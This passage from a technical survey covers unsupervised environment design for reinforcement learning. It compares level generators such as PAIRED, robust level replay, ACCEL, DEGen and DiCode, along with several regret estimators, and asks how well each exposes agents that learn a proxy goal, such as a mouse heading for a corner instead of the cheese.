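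Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapt their guarantee to such cases by adding a term to the permitted loss. The term is the smallest worst-case regret any policy can reach over the whole level space, minus the smallest average regret any policy can reach on the deployment levels. If deployment contains only ordinary mazes, this term is 1 − 0 = 1. The guarantee then allows a loss of 1 + ε in mazes where the mouse can earn at most 0.9, so every policy satisfies it.

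The damage depends on how large the irreducible regret is. In the corridor with the hidden cheese, it is only about 0.05, so adding that corridor to the level space would not stop the adversary from choosing a maze in which heading for the corner gives a regret of 0.90.

Dennis and colleagues identify two conditions under which hidden information does no serious harm. First, outcomes must divide into successes and failures, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the range of returns within either group. Second, a single policy must succeed in every level where success is possible. Every minimax regret policy then succeeds in all of those levels. A policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret of at least the gap there, while the always-successful policy's regret is below the gap in every level, so the failing policy can't have the smallest worst-case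 regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) relies on this result when it states that the equilibrium policy must be able to solve all solvable levels.

The T-mazes violate the second condition, since no policy succeeds in both. The first condition can depend on even a minor setting such as the discount factor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 0.999, which makes reaching the cheese within 128 moves worth between 0.88 and 1, while failing is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success on the last move would be worth only about 0.28. Successes would then differ by up to about 0.72, more than the 0.28 between the slowest success and failure, so the first condition would fail.

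### Solving the game again without the worst levels

Beukman and colleagues respond to stagnation by solving the minimax regret game repeatedly. The first round produces a policy and an adversary that settles on certain levels, such as the two T-mazes. In the second round, the adversary may no longer choose those levels. The policy must act as it did before whenever its history of observations and actions could have arisen from the first policy acting in the excluded levels, but it may change in all other situations. The rounds continue until the adversaries have together chosen every level.

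In the combined example, the mouse would keep guessing at the fork, and the second adversary could choose only among ordinary mazes. Regret would be highest in those where the mouse walks past the cheese to the corner, so the adversary would bring those mazes back into training.

The team proves that regret in the excluded levels stays the same in each round, because the policy's behaviour there can't change. They also prove that the highest regret among the remaining levels can't go up, because keeping the old policy is always an option. They call a policy that has been through all the rounds *Bayesian level-perfect*. It keeps the original worst-case guarantee and usually gains further ones. But it may not have the lowest possible worst-case regret in the later levels, because in a level that begins just like a T-maze, the agent must repeat its earlier behaviour for as long as the two look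 alike.

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is their algorithm to approximate this. It trains from one level buffer for a fixed number of steps, then starts another and rejects any level that the agent can't tell apart from those in earlier buffers. It keeps a single policy and updates it only on the parts of an episode that couldn't have come from an earlier buffer. In theory there could be as many buffers as levels, but the researchers use only a few, such as four.

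The experiments compared ReMiDi with a standard regret-based method, giving both the exact regret so that estimation errors couldn't explain the results. When the level space combined T-mazes and ordinary mazes, the standard method trained almost exclusively on T-mazes and did poorly on a separate set of ordinary ones. ReMiDi chose T-mazes at first, then moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the test set. In another experiment, the adversary could blank out the agent's observations. The standard method trained almost entirely on levels where the agent couldn't see and, surprisingly, still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi.

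The clearest case was a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The agent earned 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. The adversary could reveal the answer or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the reward by 10. When the answer is hidden, random guessing has an expected return of about −9.7, and the best possible return is 10. Regret is therefore nearly 20, compared with at most 2 when the answer is visible. As a result, the standard method trained almost exclusively on hidden answers, and its agent failed even when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent always chose correctly when it could see the answer. With the answer hidden, both agents were right about one time in 64, the best possible rate.

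A simulated robot task gave similar results. The adversary could ask for ordinary walking or for an arbitrary action that the robot could not know. A four-legged robot trained with ReMiDi had an average walking return of 257, compared with −50 for the standard method.

Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain a lot of irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that such regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to imperfect measures of regret, which make the adversary less likely to keep choosing levels with irreducible regret, so they expect stagnation to matter more as the measures improve. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a history could have occurred in an earlier level. The team could compute this exactly in its small environments, but doing so may be impractical in larger ones.

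None of these tests involved a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a similar refinement for partially observable environments, but the mouse could see the whole level in all three of their games.

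## Generating the environments: PAIRED, level replay and ACCEL

An objective such as regret can rank levels, but a training system also needs a way to produce them. An adversary can score only a tiny fraction of the possible mazes, so the results depend heavily on which ones it tries. Researchers have mostly used three approaches: training a network to build levels from scratch, drawing levels at random and keeping those with high regret, or making small changes to levels already kept.

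The experiments described below, including those from 2026, all measure how well agents perform, not whether they have learned a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did try level replay and ACCEL against proxies.

### PAIRED: learning to build levels

PAIRED, the method from Dennis and colleagues, trains three neural networks together. The *protagonist* is the agent that the designer wants to train, the *antagonist* is a second agent that plays the same levels, and the *adversary* builds the levels. In the maze experiments, each round had four steps:

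1. The adversary starts with an empty grid and places the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. At each step it observes the grid so far, the step number and a random vector that changes from level to level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
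4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents get 0 and so does the adversary. Its reward is highest on levels where the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails. Among those, easy levels give the most reward, because the antagonist's return is higher when it reaches the goal quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a protagonist that fails, the adversary gets about 0.90 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 11 moves and about 0.50 for one that takes 70. Once the protagonist can solve the easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones to get any reward. In the experiments, the paths to the goal did grow longer as training went on.

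Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED produces a minimax regret policy under two conditions. First, the three networks must reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Second, the adversary and the antagonist must be unable to do better by changing together. They treat the adversary and the antagonist as a single player that picks a level and a way of playing it. This player gains whatever the protagonist loses, so the game is zero-sum with two players, and the minimax theorem implies that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy.

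The cheese maze illustrates why the second condition matters. Suppose the adversary always puts the cheese in the corner, and both agents always take the same shortest path there. Neither agent could improve its return in these mazes, even by learning to look for cheese. If the adversary alone changed and moved the cheese, both agents would still walk to the corner and get equal returns, so the adversary would gain nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist has the wrong goal. There would be regret only if the adversary moved the cheese and the antagonist also learned to fetch it.

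Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues can guarantee only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. Two identical corner-seeking mice meet that standard. PAIRED updates the adversary and the antagonist separately, so it does not enforce the second condition.

The main test of PAIRED was whether its protagonists could solve human-designed mazes that were much harder than a typical random level. The agents saw only the squares near them. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against a lowest-return adversary and 0 percent for agents trained with domain randomization. In another, called Maze, the figures were 18 percent, 0 and 0. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs. On easier layouts, such as four connected rooms, the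 other methods also did reasonably well.

### Why PAIRED is hard to train

Later researchers had trouble getting good results from PAIRED. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the difficulty of training the adversary. In the paper's maze game, the adversary must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward, so it gets little information about which choices helped. The reward also depends on two agents that keep changing.

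They document two resulting failures. The first is *entropy collapse*, in which the adversary stops exploring and settles on a narrow range of designs. Entropy here measures how varied a network's choices are. In one set of mazes, the adversary placed fewer and fewer walls during training, which left the agents poorly prepared for complicated layouts.

The second failure occurred in a car-racing game, where the adversary draws a track by choosing 12 control points. Early on, it found tracks that the antagonist happened to drive better than the protagonist. The protagonist never caught up, so the adversary was still rewarded for even very simple tracks, and the tracks became simpler still. After 5 million steps, the protagonist couldn't complete tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both had trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm. An adversary in this state is rewarded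 for the protagonist's lack of skill, so nothing pushes it towards levels that would expose a proxy goal.

Mediratta and colleagues tried three repairs:

- **An entropy bonus** gives all three networks extra reward for varied choices.
- **Behavioural cloning** trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist.
- **Evolutionary search** replaces the learned adversary with random edits to stored levels, while still using the gap between the two agents as the score.

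After training in mazes with 25 obstacles, agents trained with plain PAIRED solved 24 percent of 12 test mazes on average. Adding the entropy bonus raised this to 45 percent, and adding both the bonus and one-way cloning raised it to 59 percent. Cloning without the bonus lowered it to 18 percent. The bonus with two-way cloning worked best in car racing, while the bonus alone worked best in mazes with up to 60 obstacles. Evolutionary search did worse than ACCEL, which also edits stored levels but scores them differently.

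Cloning makes the two agents more alike, which is a drawback if the aim is to find proxy goals. An antagonist that heads for the corner can pass on that habit, shrinking the gap that should reveal the problem.

The repairs haven't made PAIRED reliable everywhere. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, with levels that varied in slope, stairs, gaps and other terrain features. PAIRED did worse than robust level replay, described next, on four of the five. On the Unitree Go1, for example, it succeeded on 28.9 percent of random low-difficulty levels, compared with 45.9 percent for replay. One-way cloning changed PAIRED's success on such levels by at most 1.3 percentage points on any robot. Two-way cloning gave the best results of any method on Boston Dynamics' Spot but left the Unitree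 Go2 almost unable to walk, with 0.2 percent success. All the PAIRED variants took nearly twice as long to run because they simulate a second agent. The comparison didn't include a separate variant with the larger entropy bonus that Mediratta and colleagues used in getting their best results.

### Robust level replay: sampling and keeping

A simpler approach is to leave the building to chance and put the effort into selection. *Prioritized level replay* draws random levels and returns to the ones that look most useful. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, turned it into a minimax regret method, usually called robust prioritized level replay. It repeats these steps:

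1. Decide at random, with fixed odds, whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
2. To try a new level, draw one from the base distribution and let the agent play it without updating the policy.
3. Estimate the agent's regret in that level, and put the level in the buffer if its score is among the K highest so far.
4. To replay, pick a stored level, let the agent play it, and update the policy on the result.
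5. Score the replayed level again, so that it can drop out of the buffer once the agent has mastered it.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) specifies that each score depends on the agent's last episode in the level. Scores therefore go out of date as the policy changes, and the rule for picking stored levels has to allow for this. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* gives the rule as a mixture of two terms:

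P(level i) = (1 − τ) × wᵢ / Σw + τ × aᵢ / Σa, with wᵢ = (1 / rankᵢ)^(1/β)

The level with the highest score has rank 1. The number aᵢ measures how long ago the agent last trained on level i, τ sets how much aᵢ counts, and β controls how strongly the rule favours the top ranks. With three stored levels, β = 1 and τ = 0, the rule picks the levels ranked 1, 2 and 3 about 55, 27 and 18 percent of the time. Raising τ makes the agent return sooner to levels with old scores.

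The original version of level replay also trained on the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues show why this weakens the guarantee. They model training as a game with two teachers, one that maximizes regret and supplies a share p of the training levels, and another that supplies the rest at random. If returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then at a Nash equilibrium:

worst-case regret ≤ smallest possible worst-case regret + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

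In the cheese maze, returns lie between 0 and 1, so the extra term is 2(1 − p). If half of training uses random levels, the term equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. With 5 percent random levels it is 0.1, and with none it is zero. The researchers also construct environments where the loss comes within a constant factor of this bound. Training on random levels favors policies that do well on average, which can pull the policy away from one that handles the worst cases.

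The robust version therefore uses new levels only for scoring. It performed better than the original even though the agent learns nothing from those episodes. In car racing, it scored significantly higher on 20 replicas of Formula One circuits after training on half as much data, with half as many updates. In the mazes, both versions significantly outperformed PAIRED after 250 million training steps, even when PAIRED had trained for 3 billion.

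The guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues don't prove that training reaches one. It also assumes that the first teacher maximizes regret, but the algorithm picks the levels with the highest estimated regret from a random sample.

Replay also can't find levels that the base distribution doesn't contain, and rare levels take many draws to find. If 1 maze in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner, 1,000 draws have a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and 3,000 draws have a 95 percent chance. The buffer can keep that maze and replay it for as long as the mouse fails there, so training can use it far more often than 1 time in 1,000. But if only one maze in a billion is like this, a million draws have a 0.1 percent chance of finding one.

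Jiang and colleagues also replaced the random draws with PAIRED's learned adversary, kept the buffers, and trained only on replayed levels. This combination, REPAIRED, did better than PAIRED in both games. In car racing it still did worse than domain randomization, so storing good levels only partly made up for the adversary's poor designs.

### ACCEL: editing the levels that worked

Random draws waste information, because finding one useful level doesn't make the next draw any better. ACCEL, introduced by Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, adds an editing step to robust replay:

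1. Begin with simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. Pick a stored level as in replay, and train the agent on it.
3. Make a few random changes to that level, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal.
4. Let the agent play the edited level without updating the policy, and estimate its regret.
5. Store the edited level if its score is high enough, and update the score of the original.
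6. From time to time, draw and score a fresh level as well.

The algorithm can edit any level it has stored, so small changes accumulate over many generations and turn empty rooms into intricate mazes. Parker-Holder and colleagues present three mazes descended from one ancestor that look alike from the starting square but require different routes, so an agent that memorized one route would fail in the others.

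ACCEL relies on the assumption that similar levels have similar regret. For proxy goals, it therefore seems better suited to producing more distinguishing levels from an existing one than to finding the first. Suppose the buffer already has a maze with the cheese far from the corner. Changing a wall leaves the cheese where it is, so the edited maze also distinguishes the two goals unless the new wall seals off the cheese. But if the cheese is in the corner, an edit must move it to distinguish the goals, and regret can then jump from 0 to about 0.90 in one step, with no intermediate levels to guide the search.

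ACCEL produced more capable agents than the other methods. On 51-by-51 mazes, much larger than those in training, ACCEL agents solved 53 percent, replay agents solved 25 percent, and agents from the other methods failed. In a game where a two-legged walker crosses rough ground, ACCEL reached about 75 percent of the best possible performance, almost three times the score of replay, the next best method. In a variant with fewer adjustable terrain features, ACCEL agents solved only 12 percent of extremely challenging levels, and replay agents solved 1 percent.

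Part of this success comes from starting with simple levels. When Parker-Holder and colleagues added editing and a simple start to replay separately, editing helped in both games, and in the walking game the simple start mattered more. Gilewicz and colleagues tested this with a control that trained robots only on random terrain at a tenth of full difficulty, with no adversary. On the Go1, this control solved 61.6 percent of the low-difficulty random levels, while ACCEL solved 53.7 percent. On terrain types that no method had trained on, ACCEL solved 45.1 percent and the control solved 38.6 percent. An easy start was enough for familiar kinds of terrain, but selecting and editing levels seems to have helped with unfamiliar ones.

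The same benchmark compared all 14 methods on four sets of levels for each of the five robots. ACCEL was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in 11 of the 20 comparisons. Domain randomization over the full range of difficulty did not reach that standard in any of them. The most consistent method, which reached it in 13, was a standard robotics curriculum that moves a robot to rougher ground when it succeeds and to easier ground when it struggles. A designer who only wants a capable robot may therefore not need an adversary. But this curriculum varies only the difficulty, and a mouse that heads for the corner can handle mazes of any difficulty as long as the cheese is in the corner.

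### Generators from 2026

Both replay and ACCEL depend on random changes, and useful random changes become rarer as levels grow. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* returns to the learned builder with DEGen, which builds each level while the agent is playing it. The level starts blank. Whenever unfilled squares come into the agent's view, the builder fills them in before the agent moves.

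This gives the generator more frequent feedback. Common regret estimates average some quantity Gₜ over the T moves of an episode. A PAIRED-style builder finishes the level before the first move, so it receives the whole average as a single reward at the end. DEGen can divide it among the building steps:

reward for a building step = (1/T) × the sum of Gₜ over the moves between that step and the next

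If regret rises just after the generator places a wall, the reward for that wall reflects the increase. The generator also never builds parts of the level that the agent doesn't see, which would add noise without affecting the score.

In ordinary 13-by-13 mazes, DEGen started more slowly than the replay methods but eventually matched or slightly exceeded them. A learned generator that built each maze in advance did far worse than all the others. The researchers then added a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a small minority the door blocks the way and the agent has to fetch the key first. DEGen did best in this game, and its lead was large when training used 17-by-17 and 21-by-21 mazes. A new regret estimate contributed to the results and also improved replay and ACCEL.

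Levels that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one can be similarly rare, so DEGen looks promising for generating them. But it takes about four times as long to train as replay or ACCEL, and it requires information about which parts of a level affect each observation. It also depends on the agent having a limited view. The mouse in the cheese maze sees the whole grid before its first move, so DEGen would have to build the whole level at once and would lose its main advantage.

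A language model can also create unusual levels by writing them as programs. *Dreaming in Code* does this for Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat. Its system, DiCode, picks a stored level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants it solves less than a quarter of the time. The language model receives a description of that level and the agent's success rates, describes a new level, and then writes it in Python. A short trial run filters out programs that crash. The agent trains on a mixture of new and stored levels, with a fifth of the simulation reserved for the ordinary game.

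After 2 billion steps, DiCode agents had an average return of 48.55 in unseen Craftax worlds. The best alternative, an agent trained on the ordinary game with no curriculum, reached 41.59. DiCode agents defeated a gnome warrior in 15 percent of episodes, while agents from the other methods never defeated one. The gains depended on feedback, and the average return fell to 41.12 when the language model was given neither the earlier level nor the agent's results. It was 42.82 when the model could choose each level's goal but not change the world or its rules.

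DiCode's level space is much larger than a fixed list of parameters. The older methods in the comparison could choose only the random seed that set the terrain, while DiCode's language model could also change starting equipment, combat rules and goals. A generator like this might separate the cheese from the corner even if the designer had never made the cheese's position adjustable. However, this freedom also creates more ways for the reward to go wrong. DiCode needed a large bonus for completing each level's goal, because agents otherwise collected the game's easy early rewards and ignored the goal. DiCode also ranks levels by learnability, which overlooks any level that the agent always fails. *SPADE* (2026) also generates environments as executable programs, but uses a form of regret based on hints.

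These systems may generate thousands of levels, which isn't practical if each one takes a lot of resources. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, limit the teacher to 50 levels per agent. Their teacher, SHED, chooses the settings for the next training level based on the agent's scores on 10 to 15 fixed evaluation levels. It earns a reward when those scores improve, minus a penalty if they improve unevenly. To learn from fewer real agents, SHED also trains on artificial examples of how an agent's scores change. A diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise, produces these examples.

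SHED outperformed ACCEL and PAIRED in a lunar-landing game, the walking game and mazes. The budget put the older methods at a disadvantage, because each agent received only 1,000 updates, compared with 30,000 in the original ACCEL walking experiment. The saving also applies only to later agents, because training the teacher took about 2,500 levels.

SHED looks less suited to finding unknown proxies. If all its evaluation mazes have the cheese in the corner, the teacher can't distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that seeks the corner. Li and colleagues justify using a small evaluation set by assuming that small changes to a level cause only small changes in performance, but moving the cheese out of the corner can violate that assumption.

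### Choosing a generator

The table compares the generators for a designer who wants to find distinguishing levels. The advice on when to use each one is inferred from how it works and from its capability results.

| Generator | Source of levels | When to consider it | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED with repairs | A network builds each level from nothing | Random levels almost never have the needed structure, and there is time to tune the training | Unstable, nearly twice the running time, and can miss a proxy that both agents share |
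| Robust level replay | Random draws, keeping those with high estimated regret | Distinguishing levels are uncommon in the base distribution but common enough to find by sampling | Can't find levels that the base distribution lacks |
| ACCEL | Small edits to stored levels | Distinguishing levels are rare but resemble one another, and edits can change the feature that matters | May never find the first one if edits leave that feature alone |
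| DEGen | A network builds the level during play | Levels are large and the agent sees only a part at a time | About four times the training time of replay or ACCEL |
| DiCode | A language model writes programs | The designer can't list everything that should vary as parameters | Needs a custom interface for each domain and a reward that stays correct in new worlds |
| SHED | A trained teacher sets a few parameters | Levels are expensive and there are many agents to train | Needs about 2,500 levels to train the teacher, and may scale poorly to many parameters |

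## Estimating regret when the best achievable return is unknown

Most of these generators need a regret estimate for every level they consider. A training system can measure the current policy's return by running it in the level a few times, but measuring the best achievable return requires a policy that already plays the level perfectly. Jiang and colleagues point out that the best return also differs from level to level. A mouse that earns 0 in a maze has a regret of 0 if walls enclose the cheese, but its regret could be close to 1 if it walked past the cheese.

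The guarantee against proxy goals weakens as the regret of the adversary's chosen levels falls further below the maximum, and errors in the regret estimates add to that shortfall. If every estimate is within e of the true regret, the level with the highest estimate has a true regret within 2e of the maximum. With e at 0.05, an adversary that searched every level would choose one whose true regret is within 0.1 of the maximum.

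### Solving the level exactly

In a simple environment, ordinary software can calculate the best return. For the cheese mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths through a network, and converted the path length into a return. If no path exists, the best return is 0. In the variant with the dish, touching the dish ends the episode, so the solver treats the dish as a wall unless the cheese is on it.

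The keys-and-chests game is harder to solve because the order of collection matters. With 3 keys and 10 chests, there are 6 orders for the keys, 720 ordered choices of 3 chests and 5 ways to interleave them so that a key always comes before the chest it opens. The solver checks all 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 sequences and keeps the best.

The team subtracted the mouse's average return over recent attempts from this maximum and called the result the *oracle-latest* estimate. They used this estimate to simulate a better estimator than is available for most tasks. The solver needs only the map and the intended reward, so the designer doesn't have to know the proxy.

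Where no such solver exists, a designer can train one. FARR, a method from 2022, trains a separate policy for each level it scores. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation when a policy needs many interactions to converge. It would rarely be practical for an adversary that scores thousands of levels.

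### The antagonist's return

PAIRED replaces the best achievable return with the best return of its antagonist, and subtracts the protagonist's average return from that.

Dennis and colleagues note that the gap between the two agents' returns equals the true regret if the antagonist has trained to optimality in that level. They use the return from the antagonist's best attempt because this reduces noise and gives the adversary more accurate rewards for difficult but solvable levels. In practice, the antagonist is still learning, and it learns from the same levels as the protagonist.

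When the cheese is not in the corner, the two mice that both run there earn 0. Ignoring discounting, reaching the cheese would earn 1, so the protagonist's true regret is 1 − 0 = 1, but the estimate is 0 − 0 = 0. The adversary gets no reward for building such mazes, so the antagonist gets little practice at finding cheese outside the corner.

The two agents won't always learn the same proxy, because they start from different random weights. In the maze experiment that tested colour against shape, changing only the random seed could change which one an agent preferred. But when one proxy is much easier to learn than the intended goal, both agents are likely to learn it.

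*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, by Harry Mead and colleagues, reports a similar failure that involved a missing skill rather than a proxy. In mazes with a key and a locked door, PAIRED's agents did extremely poorly on test levels that required the key. The researchers attribute this to the antagonist being as unfamiliar with keys as the protagonist. The two therefore earned similar returns on levels that required a key, and the generator was unlikely to build such levels.

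### Surprise and the best return so far

Replay methods usually avoid the cost of a second agent by using the learner's own critic. Let V(sₜ) be the return it predicts at step t and rₜ the reward at that step. The critic's one-step error is:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It is positive when the step turned out better than the critic predicted and negative when it turned out worse. *Positive value loss* (PVL) adds up the errors from each step onward, counts later ones less, replaces negative totals with 0 and averages over the T steps of the episode:

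PVL = (1/T) × Σₜ max(0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. Jiang and colleagues interpret PVL as the difference between achieved and predicted return, but acknowledge that it is highly biased because the predictions depend on the current policy. Mead and colleagues object that PVL gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than expected, even though the agent usually does worse than expected on hard levels.

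This bias matters when an agent pursues a proxy goal. If the critic predicts a reward at the corner and the mouse finds nothing there, the error is negative and PVL discards it. If the critic has learned to predict failure in that maze, there is no error. PVL is about 0 in both cases, apart from noise in the critic.

*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level, R_max:

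MaxMC = (1/T) × Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

The first term no longer depends on the current policy, but the second still depends on the critic. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the critic's prediction with the current policy's average return over its attempts at the level. Their *max-latest* estimate subtracts this average from the highest return ever achieved there.

Both versions need the agent to have done well in the level at least once. Suppose a corner-seeking mouse stumbles on the cheese in 2 percent of episodes in a particular maze. The chance of no success in 32 independent episodes is 0.98³², or about 52 percent. Until the first success, R_max is 0 and the max-latest estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, so the maze looks worthless. After one success, the estimate jumps to about 0.98, the true regret.

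In practice the odds may be worse, because a maze must qualify for the buffer before the mouse replays it. If the algorithm gives each new maze only one episode, it will discard 98 percent of mazes like this one. The mouse needs 149 episodes for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If it becomes more consistent about going to the corner and its accident rate falls to 0.1 percent, it needs 2,995. The best-return estimate can therefore become less reliable as the learner gets better at pursuing the proxy.

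Randomness can also make estimated regret too high. If a level sometimes gives a high return by luck, the highest recorded return may exceed what any policy could earn on average. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that misestimated regret can lead the generator to choose tasks where the agent does poorly because of randomness, or to miss informative ones.

### What the common scores track

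Rutherford and colleagues tested whether PVL and MaxMC identify useful levels in a navigation task where a robot senses nearby walls with a laser scanner. They took the best agent trained by level replay with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels on which the agent's success rates were spread evenly over ten bands from 0 to 100 percent. They ran the agent in each level again, using ten parallel copies, and compared the PVL and MaxMC scores with the agent's success rate and with learnability.

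In a solvable level of this task, regret is roughly 1 minus the success rate, so a good estimate should fall as the success rate rises. MaxMC instead rose slightly with success rate and did not correlate with learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect the cause is the critic, which has trouble predicting returns when the robot can see only its immediate surroundings.

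The level buffers had the same problem. Averaged over training, agents succeeded in 84 to 97 percent of attempts at levels in the replay and ACCEL buffers, and in the median level they succeeded at least 95 percent of the time. Average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25. A buffer like this can contain only a few levels that expose a proxy, because an agent with the wrong goal usually fails those levels.

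The team's alternative, Sampling For Learnability, chose levels with an average success rate of 59 percent and an average learnability of 0.22. To compare the agents, the researchers drew 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each agent ten times in every level. They then reran each agent in the levels where it had done worst, so that bad luck in the first runs wouldn't distort the result. In the single-robot task, all the methods had similar average success across all the levels, but agents trained on learnable levels did better on their worst ones. The extra scoring added little time. A run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 98 for a version of ACCEL that trains only on replayed levels.

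Replacing MaxMC with learnability also improved the results of replay and ACCEL, which supports the team's view that the scores were the main weakness. Even a crude rule that gave equal weight to every level the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed beat the existing methods in the robot task and one of the grid worlds. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopted learnability because of these findings.

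The best-return estimate did better in the cheese mazes, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that adversaries using max-latest chose distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would. Their mouse sees the whole maze, and max-latest uses actual returns instead of the critic's predictions. In keys and chests, where an agent is much less likely to get a high return by chance, ACCEL with max-latest did worse than domain randomization.

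### Maximised negative advantage

Mead and colleagues designed a new estimator, *maximised negative advantage* (MNA), to give high scores to levels that go worse than expected. It starts from a lower bound on regret. At any step i of an episode, one can forecast the total return by adding the rewards collected so far to the critic's prediction for the rest:

Fᵢ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(i−1) rᵢ₋₁ + γⁱV(sᵢ)

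If the environment is deterministic and the critic is accurate, an agent that repeats the first i actions and then follows the current policy can expect a return equal to the forecast Fᵢ. The best achievable return is therefore at least the highest forecast in the episode. Since F₀ is the current policy's expected return, regret is at least the highest forecast minus F₀.

A real critic makes mistakes, and looking far ahead gives more chances to pick up an overestimate. The estimator therefore uses windows of different lengths. For a window of n steps it calculates:

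G⁽ⁿ⁾ = max(F₀, F₁, …, Fₙ) − Fₙ

The last forecast replaces the first as the measure of what the policy achieves, because it relies more on actual rewards. G⁽ⁿ⁾ is large when an earlier forecast in the window was much higher than the last one. MNA takes a weighted average of G⁽ⁿ⁾ across window lengths, repeats this from every step of the episode and averages the results.

An overoptimistic critic can give an unsolvable level a high score this way. To prevent this, the researchers set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved. This filter also excludes any maze that would distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one until the mouse has reached the cheese there by accident.

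The next table works through an invented case. A mouse takes 10 moves to reach an empty corner and stays there for the rest of a 128-move episode, while reachable cheese lies elsewhere. Its critic predicts a return of 1 until the mouse arrives and 0 afterwards. The calculation omits discounting and sets λ to 0.95. If the mouse had mastered the maze and its critic were accurate, the maze would score 0 on every row.

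| Estimate | No success on record | One earlier success on record |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 1 | 1 |
| Antagonist gap, with both mice going to the corner | 0 | 0 |
| PVL | 0 | 0 |
| MaxMC | −0.08 | 0.92 |
| Max-latest | 0 | 1 |
| MNA | 0 | 0.06 |

Only the exact solver gives a positive score before the first success. MaxMC even ranks the maze below one the mouse has mastered. After a success, MNA is positive but small, since it averages a brief shortfall from the critic's prediction over a long episode. The small size is a minor weakness, because the adversary compares levels using a single estimator. A bigger weakness is that MNA depends on the critic being wrong. If the critic learned to predict 0 throughout this maze, MNA would fall to 0, while MaxMC would rise to 1.

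Mead and colleagues tested how well the estimators train capable agents. They did not test them on proxy goals. They used ordinary mazes, mazes with a key and a locked door, and Sokoban, a puzzle game where the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. The figures are average success rates, in percent, on hand-designed test levels over eight training runs.

| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
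|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76 | 52 | 0 |
| Level replay with PVL | 75 | 3 | 13 |
| Level replay with MaxMC | 83 | 29 | 36 |
| Level replay with MNA | 92 | 84 | 36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87 | 45 | 16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86 | 72 | 51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91 | 90 | 21 |

In the key mazes, the choice of estimator mattered more than the choice between replay and ACCEL. With either of the older scores, level replay did worse than domain randomization, so a poor estimate can be worse than no adversary. MNA raised the success rate to 84 percent, while Sampling For Learnability reached 68 percent. Mead and colleagues suggest that looking only at an episode's outcome may not be enough when a few levels require an extra skill.

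Sokoban is the exception. ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA, and the two scores tied in level replay. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and both estimators score those 0. The researchers suggest that many of the remaining levels are already difficult, so there is less need for a score that singles out the hardest ones.

*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores a level by how much training on it would change the policy, rather than by estimated regret. The method makes a trial update to the network, divides the squared size of the change by the step size, and then discards the update. For a small step that follows the gradient exactly, the score approximates the improvement in the training objective. In tests on unfamiliar mazes, PACE averaged 0.964 when the best and worst quarters of results were excluded, compared with 0.808 for the strongest alternative.

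Yuan and colleagues criticize regret for measuring what an agent could gain in theory, which can favour levels beyond its current ability. That property is useful for finding proxies. If a mouse always walks to the corner and its critic already predicts failure, an episode in a distinguishing maze would barely change the mouse. PACE would therefore give the maze a score near 0, even though this is when the mouse most needs to train there.

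### Checking an estimator before relying on it

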